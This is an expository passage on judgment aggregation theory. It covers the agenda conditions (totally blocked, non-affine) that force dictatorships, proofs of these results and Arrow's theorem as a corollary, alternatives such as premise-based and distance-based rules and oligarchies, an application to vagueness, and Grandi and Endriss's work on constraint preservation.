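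A set of ballots is *affine*, a term from linear algebra, if adding any three of its members in this way always gives another member. Dokow and Holzman prove that a set is affine exactly when its constraint consists entirely of requirements that certain groups of issues contain an even, or an odd, number of yeses. Such sets arise exactly when all the propositions can be expressed using only "not" and "if and only if". The number of ballots in an affine set is always a power of two, so a set of any other size is not affine. The agenda with p∨q has four rational ballots, but they do not form an affine set, because 0000 + 0101 + 1001 = 1100, and 1100 accepts both p and q while rejecting p∧q.

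Dietrich and List state the condition in terms of negation. They call an agenda *even-number negatable* if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members. For example, negating p and q in the set {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} gives {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p∧q)}, which is consistent. In the set {p, q, ¬(p↔q)}, negating p and q gives {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p↔q)}, which is still inconsistent, and so is the result of negating either of the other pairs. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2013) note that it is enough to check pairs, and that an agenda is even-number negatable exactly when it is non-affine.

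Dokow and Holzman's proof shows why this equivalence holds. Suppose that negating two members never makes a minimally inconsistent set consistent. They show that the new set is then minimally inconsistent too, so one can negate another pair, and so on. Repeating this produces every combination of answers to the same questions whose number of yeses has the same parity as in the original set. The agenda therefore excludes either all combinations with an even number of yeses on those questions or all those with an odd number. Each such exclusion is a parity requirement, and together these requirements define the rational ballots.

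On an agenda that is both totally blocked and affine, the only independent and unanimous rules are parity rules applied to a fixed group with an odd number of members. If the group has one member, the rule is a dictatorship, and if it has three or more, the rule violates monotonicity. Nehring and Puppe doubt that such a non-monotonic rule could be of practical interest. That seems right for courts and committees, but a correct statement of the theorem must still include parity rules for three or more members as an exception.

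It also settled a question about rankings. Suppose people may compare options in cyclic ways, as long as their comparisons follow some pattern that does not depend on the options' names. Kalai had expected Arrow's theorem to hold, with at least four options, for every such pattern that rules out at least one combination of comparisons. Beigman found exceptions, and Dokow and Holzman traced them to affine sets. With four options, one exception is the pattern in which each option beats an odd number of the others. With six or ten options there are no exceptions.

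### The theorems side by side

Dokow and Holzman assume that every question is open, meaning that at least one rational ballot has a yes for it and at least one has a no. Under this assumption, they prove that an agenda leaves only dictatorships, for groups of every size, exactly when it is totally blocked and not affine. The table lists this theorem with related results. A condition is *sufficient* if every agenda that meets it leaves only dictatorships, and *necessary* if every agenda that fails it permits some other rule. The number of judges is n.

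| Required besides unanimity and independence | Condition on the agenda | Sufficient for | Necessary for | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Totally blocked | n ≥ 2 | n ≥ 2 | Nehring and Puppe |
| Nothing | Totally blocked and non-affine | n ≥ 2 | n ≥ 3 | Dokow and Holzman; sufficiency also by Dietrich and List |
| Systematicity and monotonicity | Some minimally inconsistent set has at least three members | n ≥ 2 | n ≥ 3 | Nehring and Puppe |
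| Systematicity | Some minimally inconsistent set has at least three members, and the agenda is non-affine | n ≥ 2 | n ≥ 3 | Dietrich and List |

When the requirements on the rule are stronger, a weaker condition on the agenda is enough to force a dictatorship. The third condition is the one under which majority voting can fail.

Two judges are a special case because a parity rule without a dictator needs at least three judges. Unanimity fixes the outcome whenever two judges agree, so if the group accepts an issue that only one judge supports, it must still accept it when the other judge joins. Every independent and unanimous rule for two judges is therefore monotonic, and total blockedness alone is necessary and sufficient to force a dictator.

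The last two rows answer the question that List and Pettit's theorem left open about budgets and pairwise comparisons. If a committee may fund at most two of three projects, the set {p₁, p₂, p₃} is minimally inconsistent, and it becomes consistent when two of its members are negated, because only one project is then funded. So every systematic and unanimous rule for this committee is a dictatorship. The same reasoning applies to pairwise comparisons of three options, where the minimally inconsistent set is a cycle. But the budget agenda is not totally blocked, because its arrows lead only from yes to no. If the rule need not be systematic, the committee can avoid a dictator by funding only the projects that everybody supports.

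Dietrich and List also removed unanimity from their systematic theorem. This allows only one new kind of rule, the *inverse dictatorship*, in which the group always gives the opposite of one person's answers. Such a rule is guaranteed to produce rational results only if the reverse of every rational ballot is also rational. This holds for rankings, since a ranking read backwards is still a ranking, but not for the contract agenda, where the reverse of 010 is 101, which affirms liability without a breach. The corresponding result without systematicity came later. In *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, Filmus (2025) extended Dokow and Holzman's theorem to rules that need not respect unanimous answers, and he checked his main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

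Economists had come close to these conditions earlier. Wilson's 1975 theorem also uses unanimity and independence but, in the terms used here, it needs a minimally inconsistent set of at least three answers that stays minimally inconsistent when every answer is reversed. Reversing a preference cycle gives another cycle, so Wilson could derive Arrow's theorem. The agenda with p∧q and p∨q has no such set. Reversing {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} gives {¬p, ¬q, p∧q}, which is still inconsistent without ¬p or without ¬q. Rubinstein and Fishburn gave two sufficient conditions in 1986. Dokow and Holzman found that one of these was worded too loosely to exclude affine sets, so that part of the theorem is false as stated. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, calls the final form of the dictatorship theorem the "canonical theorem" of the field and regards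 it as a collective achievement.

### Why the fourth question leads to a dictator

Suppose a rule for the agenda {p, q, p∧q, p∨q} is independent, unanimous and collectively rational. A coalition of judges *wins on* an answer if the group gives that answer whenever exactly the members of the coalition give it. By independence, checking one such profile is enough to tell whether the coalition wins. The group answers each question either yes or no, so a coalition wins on an answer exactly when the remaining judges do not win on the opposite answer. By unanimity, the coalition of all judges wins on every answer, so the empty coalition wins on none.

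Winning spreads along the arrows. Consider the arrow from p to p∧q, given q, and suppose that a coalition C wins on p. Let the members of C submit 1111 and everyone else 0101:

| | p | q | p∧q | p∨q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group | 1 | 1 | must be 1 | 1 |

The group accepts p because C wins on p, and it accepts q because everyone does, so it must also accept p∧q. Exactly the members of C accept p∧q, so C wins on p∧q as well.

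The same argument works for every other arrow. If a entails b given certain other answers, suppose everyone accepts those answers, the members of C also accept a and b, and everyone else rejects both. Both kinds of ballot are possible because the inconsistent set is minimal. If C wins on a, the group must accept b, so C wins on b.

The chain in the earlier table passes through all eight answers and returns to its starting point. A coalition that wins on one answer therefore wins on all of them, so we can call it winning without specifying an answer. This means the rule is systematic, although systematicity was not an assumption. For any coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both.

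The next step is to show that the overlap of two winning coalitions also wins. Let C and D be winning coalitions. Let exactly the members of C accept p and exactly the members of D accept q. Each judge then answers the other two questions accordingly:

| | p | q | p∧q | p∨q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In C only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In D only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

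The group accepts p and q, so it must accept p∧q. The judges who accept p∧q are exactly those in both coalitions, so those judges also form a winning coalition.

A winning coalition can now be cut down to one person. Whenever a winning coalition is divided into two parts, S and T, one part wins. If S does not win, then the coalition of everyone outside S wins. The overlap of that coalition with the original one is T, so T wins. With five judges, the coalition of all five can be divided into judges 1 and 2 and judges 3, 4 and 5. If the three win, they can be divided into judge 3 and judges 4 and 5, and the process continues with whichever part wins. Since the number of judges is finite, it ends with one judge, d, who wins alone.

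Judge d is a dictator. The judges who disagree with d on a question cannot form a winning coalition, because its overlap with {d} would also have to win, and that overlap is the empty coalition, which never wins. So the judges who agree with d form a winning coalition, and the group gives d's answer on every question and in every profile.

The family of winning coalitions in this proof is an ultrafilter, as in Guilbaud's, but here four questions are enough to produce it.

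The proof does not apply to the other two test agendas. On the contract agenda, winning does not spread from no to yes. Under the rule that requires everyone's agreement, a single judge wins on ¬p but not on p, and no arrow leads from ¬p back to p. On the agenda {p, q, p↔q}, winning does spread to all six answers, but the table of overlaps changes because p↔q is accepted both by the judges who accept p and q and by those who accept neither. If C and D win, it therefore follows only that this combined coalition wins. For example, under the parity rule for three judges, each judge wins alone. Judge 1 and judge 2 then form two winning coalitions whose overlap is empty, and the combined coalition that wins is judge 3, who belongs to neither.

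For other totally blocked, non-affine agendas, the first and last steps are the same, but p and q may not vary independently. Dietrich and List therefore need two constructions in the middle. The first shows that winning coalitions still win when they gain members. It uses a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members, a and b, are both negated. Suppose that C wins but a coalition D that contains C does not, so the judges outside D win. Let the members of C reject only b from the set, let the judges outside D reject only a, and let the rest of D reject both. The group accepts a because of C, accepts b because of the judges outside D, and accepts everything else in the set unanimously. This is inconsistent, so D must win.

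The second construction uses a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members, including a, b and c. Total blockedness guarantees that such a set exists. If every minimally inconsistent set had only two members, all the arrows would hold without further assumptions, and a chain from an answer to its own negation would make that answer impossible. Let C and D be winning coalitions. The judges in both reject only c, the judges in D but not in C reject only a, and the judges outside D reject only b. Exactly the members of D accept b, so the group accepts b. Everyone in C accepts a, and others may too, so the group accepts a by the previous construction. The group accepts the remaining members of the set unanimously, so it must reject c. Only the judges in both C and D reject c, so their overlap is also a winning coalition, and the last step of the proof identifies the dictator.

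### Arrow's theorem as a corollary

To obtain Arrow's theorem, one only has to check that pairwise comparisons form a totally blocked, non-affine agenda. Write ab for "a is better than b". Without ties, the negation of ab is ba. With three options, the minimally inconsistent sets of more than two answers are the two cycles, {ab, bc, ca} and {ba, cb, ac}. Each arrow is an application of transitivity:

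| Answer | Given | Entails | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | bc | ac | a-b-c |
| ac | ba | bc | b-a-c |
| bc | ca | ba | b-c-a |
| ba | cb | ca | c-b-a |
| ca | ab | cb | c-a-b |
| cb | ac | ab | a-c-b |

This chain passes through all six answers and uses each of the six rankings once, so the agenda is totally blocked. With more options, every three of them form such a circular chain, and chains that share a pair of options connect. For example, the chain for a, b and c leads from ab to ac, and the chain for a, c and d leads from ac to dc. If the agenda were affine, the number of rankings would be a power of two. But k options have k! = 1 × 2 × … × k rankings, which is divisible by 3 when k ≥ 3, so the agenda is not affine.

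On this agenda, independence and unanimity are Arrow's two requirements, and collective rationality means that the outcome is a ranking. The agenda theorem implies that any rule satisfying all three is a dictatorship. With two options there is a single question and no chain from ab to ba, so the theorem does not apply, and majority voting satisfies all three conditions without a dictator.

The corollary is slightly weaker than what Arrow proved, because his voters may also rank options as equal. An agenda can represent such rankings too, but Dietrich and List point out that independence and unanimity are then stronger than Arrow's own conditions. Mongin describes two ways to recover the full theorem and finds both roundabout. An economist who wants only Arrow's theorem therefore has little reason to prove it this way, but the approach is useful because the same check also covers other problems.

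Suppose a committee must fund at least one of three projects and has money for at most two. The excluded ballots are 000 and 111. Reversing the answers to the third question turns these into 001 and 110, the two cyclic ballots in the ranking problem. The committee's problem is therefore equivalent to ranking three options, and it too leaves only dictatorships. Dictatorships are also the only rules left when three or more people vote on which of them belong to a group, if everyone accepts that at least one person belongs and at least one does not. Kasher and Rubinstein proved this separately in 1997, and Mongin describes how it follows from the agenda theorem.

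### Agendas that leave more than a dictator

When an agenda is not totally blocked, Dokow and Holzman construct a rule without a dictator. They divide the answers into two classes so that no arrow leads from the first to the second. Judge 1 decides every question with both answers in the first class, and judge 2 decides every question with both answers in the second. If a question has one answer in each class, the group gives the answer from the first class unless everyone rejects it. On the contract agenda, the noes can form the first class and the yeses the second, and the group then answers yes to a question only if everyone does.

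In other cases the result is less attractive. If the contract agenda also includes an unrelated proposition s, judge 1 can decide p, q and p∧q alone while the group decides s by majority, as in an example from Endriss. This rule is not a dictatorship, but judge 1 still decides the entire contract case. Nehring and Puppe conclude that the absence of total blockedness does not guarantee what they would call a genuine possibility.

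They therefore looked for the agendas that permit anonymous and monotonic rules as well. Such rules exist for every number of judges exactly when no answer has both a chain to its negation and a chain back. On these agendas, the group can take a suitable ballot as the default and depart from it on an issue only when everyone wants to. Suppose an employer must hire at least as many women as men, and several managers each propose a list that respects this. The default can be to hire every woman and no man, so the group hires a woman if at least one manager proposes her, and a man only if all of them do. The outcome contains at least as many women and at most as many men as any one manager's list, so it also meets the requirement.

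## Disputes over independence and unanimity, and the rules that give one of them up

On a totally blocked, non-affine agenda, a group that wants no dictator has to give up unanimity, independence or collective rationality. The usual proposal is to give up independence.

### What independence protects and what it ignores

If each judge wants the collective ballot to match their own honest ballot on as many questions as possible, no judge can gain by misreporting under a rule that is independent and monotonic. Endriss gives a short proof of this, which he credits to Dietrich and List. Independence lets a judge treat the questions one at a time, and monotonicity ensures that supporting an answer never makes it lose, so the honest vote is the best one on every question.

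A court that votes on p and q and deduces liability lacks this protection. It finds the defendant liable on the ballots 111, 010 and 100, which judge 2 thinks is wrong. If judge 2 falsely denies q, the breach, only judge 1 still affirms it, and the defendant is not held liable. Judge 2 gains from this only if they care more about the verdict than about the other questions, since the honest outcome, 111, and the new one, 100, each differ from 010 in two places.

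In an example of Endriss's, a judge gains by lying even if she cares only about how many answers in the outcome match her own. Three judges decide p, q and r by majority and deduce p∨q and p∨r from the results. Their ballots, with the answers in that order, are 00000, 10011 and 01111. No premise gets two votes, so the outcome is 00000, which differs from judge 3's ballot in four places. If judge 3 pretends to accept p, the outcome becomes 10011, which differs from her true ballot in only three. Deciding whether such a lie exists is NP-complete, so it can be very hard when the formulas are long, but it is easy with three judges and five questions.

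Whoever draws up the agenda may also want to influence the result. Under an independent rule, that person cannot change the group's answer to one question by adding or withdrawing others. In his 2018 survey, Mongin attributes this argument to Dietrich. The protection is incomplete because, as Mongin notes, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder found cases where the choice of language for the questions still affects the collective judgment.

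Independence requires the group to ignore its members' reasons. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, takes p to mean that the budget should be balanced and q that marijuana should be legalised. Suppose two of three members accept p∨q. They may both accept p and q, so that both propositions have a majority, or one may accept only p and the other only q, so that neither does. An independent rule must give p∨q the same answer in both cases. Mongin thinks a group should first find out how its members judge each part.

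Mongin sees no such problem for p or q alone, because the language contains nothing simpler that could express the reasons for them. A critic could reply that a richer language might express those reasons. Mongin answers that independence should then apply to the atomic propositions of the richer language. This preserves the principle but makes it depend on the choice of language, which Cariani, Pauly and Snyder had found to be open to manipulation.

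### Premise-based, sequential and distance-based rules

*Premise-based voting* takes a majority vote on some propositions, the premises, and accepts whatever follows from the results. In the contract case it accepts p and q and therefore liability, so the outcome is 111. Endriss shows that the outcome is always complete and consistent if the number of judges is odd, the premises are the atomic propositions (those without logical connectives), and the agenda contains every atomic proposition that occurs in its formulas. The method helps only when there are conclusions to deduce from the premises. When a committee votes on three projects but has money for only two, no project is a conclusion from the others. If all three count as premises, the rule is plain majority voting and the committee overspends as before.

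A *sequential rule* takes the questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority, unless the earlier answers already settle it. If the court uses the order p, q, liability, it again reaches 111. If it uses the order p, liability, q, it accepts p, rejects liability and must then reject q, which gives 100. The order q, liability, p gives 010. Each judge's ballot is therefore the outcome under some order, and whoever sets the order can choose among them. In the budget problem, the last project on the list is rejected. Sometimes the dates of the votes fix the order, as they did for the party that voted on taxes in January and on defence in June, but an accident of timing is a weak reason for adopting a policy.

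*Distance-based rules* treat ballots as wholes. They come from belief merging, where computer scientists combine conflicting databases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies one to the contract case. The Hamming distance between two ballots is the number of issues on which they differ. The rule chooses the rational ballot with the smallest total distance from the judges' ballots:

| Possible outcome | Distance from judge 1 (111) | From judge 2 (010) | From judge 3 (100) | Total |
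|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority outcome, 110, has a total distance of only 3, but it is not rational. Without a constraint, majority voting always minimises the total distance, so the distance-based rule agrees with the majority whenever the majority outcome is rational. Here the distance-based rule leaves a three-way tie, which the court must break in some other way. Two variants produce the same tie. One minimises the distance from the most dissatisfied judge, and the other, the generalised Slater rule, chooses the rational ballots closest to the majority outcome.

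Because these rules give up independence, repeating a question on the agenda can change the outcome even when no judge changes their mind. If the agenda contains the question of liability twice, in equivalent wordings, the total for 111 rises to 6 and the totals for 010 and 100 rise to 5, so the court finds no liability. If instead each of the two conditions appears twice and liability once, 111 has a total of 6 and the other two have 7, so the court finds the defendant liable.

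The rule that minimises total distance is also hard to compute. Applied to rankings, it is the Kemeny rule of voting theory, and finding its outcome is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. Premise-based voting on atomic propositions requires only counting votes and substituting the results into the other formulas.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Premise-based voting can produce a conclusion that every voter rejects. In List and Pettit's example, employees vote on three reasons for a safety device, p, q and r, and the conclusion d is p∧q∧r. Their ballots on the reasons are 101, 011 and 110, so each employee rejects d, but each reason has a majority and the group must accept d.

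The same thing cannot happen with two premises and an odd number of voters. If everyone accepts p∨q, then everyone supports p or q, so at least one of them has a majority. Mongin checks the other connectives in the same way. In the contract case, therefore, a court that votes on p and q never contradicts a unanimous view on liability.

Mongin argued in 2008 that unanimity can be *spurious*, meaning that people agree on a proposition for conflicting reasons. Suppose all three employees oppose buying the device. One thinks it would not work, another that the danger is slight, and the third that the loss of pay would be unbearable. Each rejects the other two's objections, so every objection has a majority against it. Mongin concluded that if independence is suspect because it ignores reasons, unanimity on compound propositions is suspect too. He also objected that, on a rich enough agenda, unanimity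 alone forces the outcome in every profile to be some individual's ballot.

In an example that Endriss uses for another purpose, any rational outcome that respects the judges' unanimous acceptance of a conclusion must rest on a ground that most of them reject. The conclusion holds if p is true, if q₁ and q₂ both are, or if r₁, r₂ and r₃ all are, and it appears on the agenda in two equivalent wordings. Of the twenty-one judges, one accepts only p, ten accept only the two q's, and ten accept only the three r's. They all accept the conclusion, but no premise has a majority, so premise-based voting rejects it. The Slater rule accepts the conclusion on the ground of p, which twenty judges reject. The rule that minimises total distance accepts it on the ground of the q's, which eleven reject.

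Unanimity closely resembles the Pareto principle of economics, by which a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer, and Mongin expected many economists to be reluctant to give it up. Ten years later he called the full condition normatively defensible. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, defend only a weaker version, *global* unanimity, which applies when people agree on every question at once. This version is even harder to dispute, because such people cannot disagree about any reason that the agenda contains.

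Anyone who accepts both independence and global unanimity, however, must also accept unanimity on d. Suppose everyone accepts d in some profile, for whatever reasons. Now take a second profile in which everyone submits the same ballot, which accepts d. Global unanimity requires the group to accept d in the second profile, and independence then requires it to accept d in the first. Only those who give up independence for d can therefore object that the unanimity is spurious. That objection seems more persuasive for a court, which must publish grounds for its decision, than for the firm, where the employees would bear a pay cut that none of them chose.

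### Independence for atomic propositions only

Mongin's 2008 theorem shows what happens if one keeps unanimity on every proposition but requires independence only for atomic propositions. A group may then take account of the votes on p, q and r when it decides on p∧q∧r. Despite this freedom, dictatorship returns on some agendas. One of them, in which no proposition is superfluous for the theorem, is

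{p, q, r, p∨q∨r, p∧q∧r}.

The reason lies in how the two compound propositions connect the atomic ones:

| Answer | Given | Entails |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | p∨q∨r, ¬r | q |
| q | ¬(p∧q∧r), p | ¬r |
| ¬r | p∨q∨r, ¬q | p |
| p | ¬(p∧q∧r), r | ¬q |
| ¬q | p∨q∨r, ¬p | r |
| r | ¬(p∧q∧r), q | ¬p |

The group must accept the propositions in the middle column whenever everyone does, so a coalition that wins on one answer in the chain also wins on the next, as in the proof for the court's four questions. The same coalitions therefore win on all six answers, and either a coalition or its complement wins, but never both.

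Suppose that three winning coalitions have no member in common. Let the first reject p, the second q and the third r, while everyone outside a coalition accepts the proposition it rejects. Nobody rejects all three propositions, so everyone accepts p∨q∨r. But the group rejects p, q and r, so it must reject p∨q∨r, which violates unanimity. Any three winning coalitions must therefore share a member, and from there Guilbaud's argument leads to a single voter who decides everything.

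Mongin's general theorem covers every agenda that contains the atomic propositions occurring in its formulas and meets three further conditions. First, chains of entailments, which may rely on additional assumptions, must connect all the atomic propositions and their negations. Second, at least one entailment between two of these must fail in reverse under the same assumptions. Third, some set of formulas must rule out rejecting three given answers together but allow any one of them to hold alone, as p∨q∨r does.

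Removing p∨q∨r from the agenda breaks the chain, because no arrow then leads from a no to a yes. The group can then accept an atomic proposition only when everyone accepts it, and deduce its other judgments from these. If everyone rejects p∧q∧r, each person rejects some premise, so the group rejects at least one premise and therefore the conjunction, and the employees would keep their pay rise. With p∨q∨r on the agenda, this rule violates unanimity on the ballots 100, 010 and 001, because everyone accepts the disjunction but the group accepts no premise. Premise-based majority voting preserves unanimity, for three or more people, on any agenda with at most two atomic propositions. It also does so on larger agendas if every compound proposition is equivalent to an "or" of two literals or to the negation of such an "or".

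Dietrich and Mongin later extended the theorem to premises of any kind, and Mongin's survey applies it to the contract case. If the judges take the law for granted, the premises are p and q, and majority voting on them is safe. If they also vote on the law, it is not:

| | p | q | Law: r ↔ (p∧q) | Liable (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
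| Majority on premises | 1 | 1 | 1 | must be 1 |

A court that votes on the premises and derives its verdict from them can find a defendant liable when no judge does. Unanimity on all propositions would prevent this, but if the law is among the premises, every rule that satisfies it and is independent on the premises gives one judge control of the premises. Mongin points out, for atomic premises, that this impossibility disappears if unanimity, like independence, covers only the premises. The court can then vote on the premises, but it has to accept an occasional verdict that no judge supports.

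### When the group may leave questions open

Another response to the impossibility results is to let the group suspend judgment. The philosopher Gärdenfors objected that completeness demands too much of both groups and individuals. In *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (2006), he dropped it but still required the group's judgments to be *deductively closed*, meaning that the group accepts every agenda proposition that follows from those it accepts. Under his conditions, dictatorship gives way to oligarchy: there is a smallest set of people whose joint acceptance of a proposition is enough for the group to accept it, though it may not be necessary.

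Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, strengthened this result by replacing Gärdenfors's infinite, logically rich agenda with one that need only be totally blocked and non-affine. They proved that an independent rule that respects global unanimity and always gives a deductively closed outcome must be a full oligarchy, in which the group accepts exactly those propositions that every oligarch accepts. They did not assume that the outcome is consistent. For three or more people, the agenda conditions are also necessary. Dokow and Holzman independently proved closely related theorems.

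These oligarchies leave a question open when their members disagree, whereas the earlier one on the contract agenda answered "no". Suppose the court judges p, q, p∧q and p∨q, and judges 1, 2 and 3 submit the ballots 1111, 0101 and 1001. If judges 1 and 3 are the oligarchs, the court accepts p and p∨q and takes no view on q or p∧q. If all three are oligarchs, it accepts p∨q and takes no view on the other three propositions.

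The dictatorship proof shows where the difference arises. A coalition that wins on one proposition still wins on the others along the chain of entailments, and the overlap of two winning coalitions still wins. But a coalition and its complement can now both lose, because the group may accept neither a proposition nor its negation. One can therefore no longer keep dividing a winning coalition until a single judge remains. The process stops at the overlap of all the winning coalitions, whose members are the oligarchs.

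Every oligarch has a veto on every question, so enlarging the oligarchy to make it fairer means that it settles fewer questions. The only anonymous version includes everybody. Gibbard had found similar oligarchies for rankings in 1969, when he required the group's strict preferences to be transitive but not its indifference between options. Letting individuals abstain as well does not avoid oligarchy. Dietrich and List obtain the same oligarchies even if the group's judgment on a proposition may depend on the votes on its negation as well as the votes on the proposition itself.

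More attractive rules are available only if the group may also fail to accept what follows from its judgments. Suppose five judges require four votes to accept any proposition, and three of them submit 111, one 100 and one 010. Then p and q pass with four votes each, while p∧q gets three and its negation two. The court's judgments are consistent, but it finds a contract and a breach without taking a position on liability, which follows from them.

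### Vague language as an aggregation problem

List and colleagues apply these theorems to vagueness in the philosophy of language. In a nineteenth-century case in New York, an inspector of fish oil demanded 75 dollars for inspecting three casks of whale oil. People at the time commonly called whales fish, though zoologists did not. Each way of fixing the meanings of words is a "perspective", which makes every sentence true or false. A theory of vagueness then works like an aggregation rule, with perspectives in place of judges and truth "all things considered" in place of the collective judgment.

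No rule that accepts every profile of perspectives can combine global unanimity, independence, *sensitivity* (every perspective can make a difference to the outcome) and *classical truth* (every sentence is true or false, never both, and the true ones are consistent together). The main theories differ in what they give up:

| Theory | When a sentence is true | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic theory | It is true on the one correct perspective, which we may not know | Sensitivity |
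| Supervaluationism | It is true on every perspective | A truth value for every sentence |
| Subvaluationism | It is true on at least one perspective | The ban on sentences that are both true and false |
| Strong Kleene logic | Atomic sentences as in supervaluationism, compound ones by fixed rules from their parts | Independence, and a truth value for every sentence |

The epistemic theory, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, corresponds to a dictatorship. It holds that there is a fact about where baldness begins, even if nobody can discover it. Supervaluationism is the oligarchy that includes every perspective. It is the only rule that satisfies the other conditions when truth need only be closed under logical consequence. Subvaluationism violates that closure because it counts both "whale oil is fish oil" and its negation as true, but not their conjunction, which is true on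 no perspective. List and colleagues prove that subvaluationism is the only rule that satisfies the remaining conditions together with a mirror-image condition on the sentences that are not true.

Spurious unanimity also has a counterpart in supervaluationism. If a king is a borderline case of baldness, supervaluationists count neither "the king is bald" nor "the king is not bald" as true. Yet they count "the king is bald or not bald" as true because it is true on every perspective, on some because he is bald and on the rest because he is not. Critics find this odd, and Strong Kleene logic gives the whole sentence no truth value when its parts have none. Strong Kleene is in effect a premise-based rule with atomic sentences as the premises and non-classical inference. The Logic of Paradox does the same starting from subvaluationism, so borderline sentences are both true and false.

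A majority of perspectives could determine the truth if the profiles were restricted. With a single vague word such as "bald", the perspectives can be ordered by where they draw the boundary, and the majority agrees with the perspective in the middle. List and colleagues see no reason to expect such an order when several vague words interact. Their characterisation of supervaluationism still holds with infinitely many perspectives, but the dictatorship theorem does not, because an ultrafilter on an infinite set need not single out one member. Classical truth is then possible without a single correct perspective, and List and colleagues leave open what this means for the epistemic theory.

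## Unanimity and neutrality as the preservation of simple constraints, 2010 to 2013

The theorems about dictators and oligarchs start from one set of questions, and so one set of rational ballots, and determine which rules always produce a rational outcome from those ballots. Most of them also assume independence. *Lifting Rationality Assumptions in Binary Aggregation* (Grandi and Endriss, 2010) instead starts from a whole family of constraints, such as all those that require two issues to have the same answer, and determines which rules preserve every constraint in the family. It does not assume independence, so its results also apply to premise-based and distance-based rules once ties are broken.

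The motivation came from computer science. An economist can study one institution and its constraint in depth, but a designer of software agents that pool their judgments may not know in advance which constraints the agents will face. In a talk on this work, *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*, Endriss (2012) therefore contrasted the usual method of social choice theory with an "AI approach" that can handle many constraints and many axioms at once.

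### Languages of constraints

Fix a list of issues. A *language* L is any set of constraints on them, for example all literals or all clauses. Each language picks out two classes of rules:

- CR[L] is the class of rules that preserve every constraint in L.
- F_L[AX] is the class of rules that satisfy a list of axioms, AX, whenever all the ballots satisfy some constraint in L.

The second definition needs L because a rule may satisfy an axiom on the rational profiles and violate it elsewhere. F[AX], without the subscript, is the class of rules that satisfy the axioms on all profiles. Grandi and Endriss looked for equations of the form

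CR[L] = F_L[AX],

which give axioms that are both necessary and sufficient for preserving L.

Adding conjunctions of constraints already in L does not change CR[L]. If every ballot satisfies a conjunction, every ballot satisfies both of its parts, so a rule that preserves both parts gives an outcome that satisfies the conjunction. Adding formulas logically equivalent to members of L does not change CR[L] either, since preservation depends only on which ballots satisfy a formula. A rule that preserves all literals therefore preserves all conjunctions of literals, called *cubes*. A rule that preserves all clauses preserves every constraint, since every constraint is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses.

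The converse fails for single constraints, because a rule can preserve a conjunction without preserving both its parts. The majority rule does not preserve p₁∨p₂∨p₃, since the ballots 100, 010 and 001 give 000. But it preserves (p₁∨p₂∨p₃)∧p₁, which is equivalent to p₁.

Adding tautologies and contradictions to L does not change CR[L] either. Every outcome satisfies a tautology, and no ballot satisfies a contradiction, so every rule preserves both. In their fuller paper of 2013, Grandi and Endriss proved that once L contains all tautologies and contradictions and is closed under conjunction and logical equivalence, adding any other constraint φ shrinks CR[L], because some rule preserves every constraint in L but not φ.

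To construct the rule, take a profile with one person for each ballot that satisfies φ. Some ballot B* violates φ but satisfies every constraint in L that all these people satisfy. Otherwise, every ballot that violates φ would also violate some constraint in L that all these people satisfy. The conjunction of those constraints would be equivalent to φ, so φ would belong to L. Take a dictatorship and change its outcome in this one profile to B*. The new rule still preserves L but not φ.

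For instance, let L be the language of cubes on two issues and let φ be p₁↔p₂. Suppose two people submit 00 and 11. They disagree on both issues, so a rule can return 10, which violates φ, without violating any literal that both people satisfy.

The construction needs as many people as there are ballots satisfying φ, so the classes contain rules for groups of every finite size. Grandi's doctoral thesis, *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints* (2012), shows the problem with a group of one. A one-person rule that preserves all literals must return that person's ballot, so it also preserves p₁↔p₂.

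There is a simple example for two people and three issues, although Grandi thought such examples were hard to find for larger groups. Suppose a rule preserves every clause with at most two literals, and both ballots satisfy p₁∨p₂∨p₃. Each person then accepts at least one issue, so both ballots satisfy a clause of at most two literals made up of one accepted issue from each ballot. The outcome must satisfy this clause, and therefore p₁∨p₂∨p₃. The rule thus preserves p₁∨p₂∨p₃, although this constraint is not equivalent to any conjunction of shorter clauses.

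For a class G of rules, LF[G] is the set of constraints that every rule in G preserves. If L is closed in the way just described, LF[CR[L]] = L, so the rules that preserve a language determine it completely. However, the constraints that a class of rules preserves may not determine that class. If G contains only the majority rule, CR[LF[G]] contains the majority rule and also every dictatorship, because a dictatorship preserves every constraint.

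### Unanimity

The central theorem is that a rule preserves every literal exactly when it is unanimous:

CR[literals] = F_literals[unanimity].

Suppose first that a rule is unanimous and the constraint is the literal pⱼ. In a rational profile everyone accepts issue j, so the group accepts it and the outcome satisfies the constraint. If the constraint is ¬pⱼ, everyone rejects issue j, so the group rejects it too.

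Now suppose that a rule preserves every literal, and take any profile in which everyone accepts issue j. Every ballot satisfies pⱼ, so the outcome must satisfy it too, which means that the group accepts the issue. If everyone rejects the issue, the same reasoning applies to ¬pⱼ. Hence the rule is unanimous.

A rule that preserves two constraints also preserves their conjunction, so the theorem holds for cubes as well. If a council must repair a bridge and must not raise bus fares, every unanimous rule respects both requirements, however it decides the remaining issues. The subscript on the right-hand side makes no difference here, because unanimity requires something only when everyone agrees on an issue, and then all the ballots satisfy a literal.

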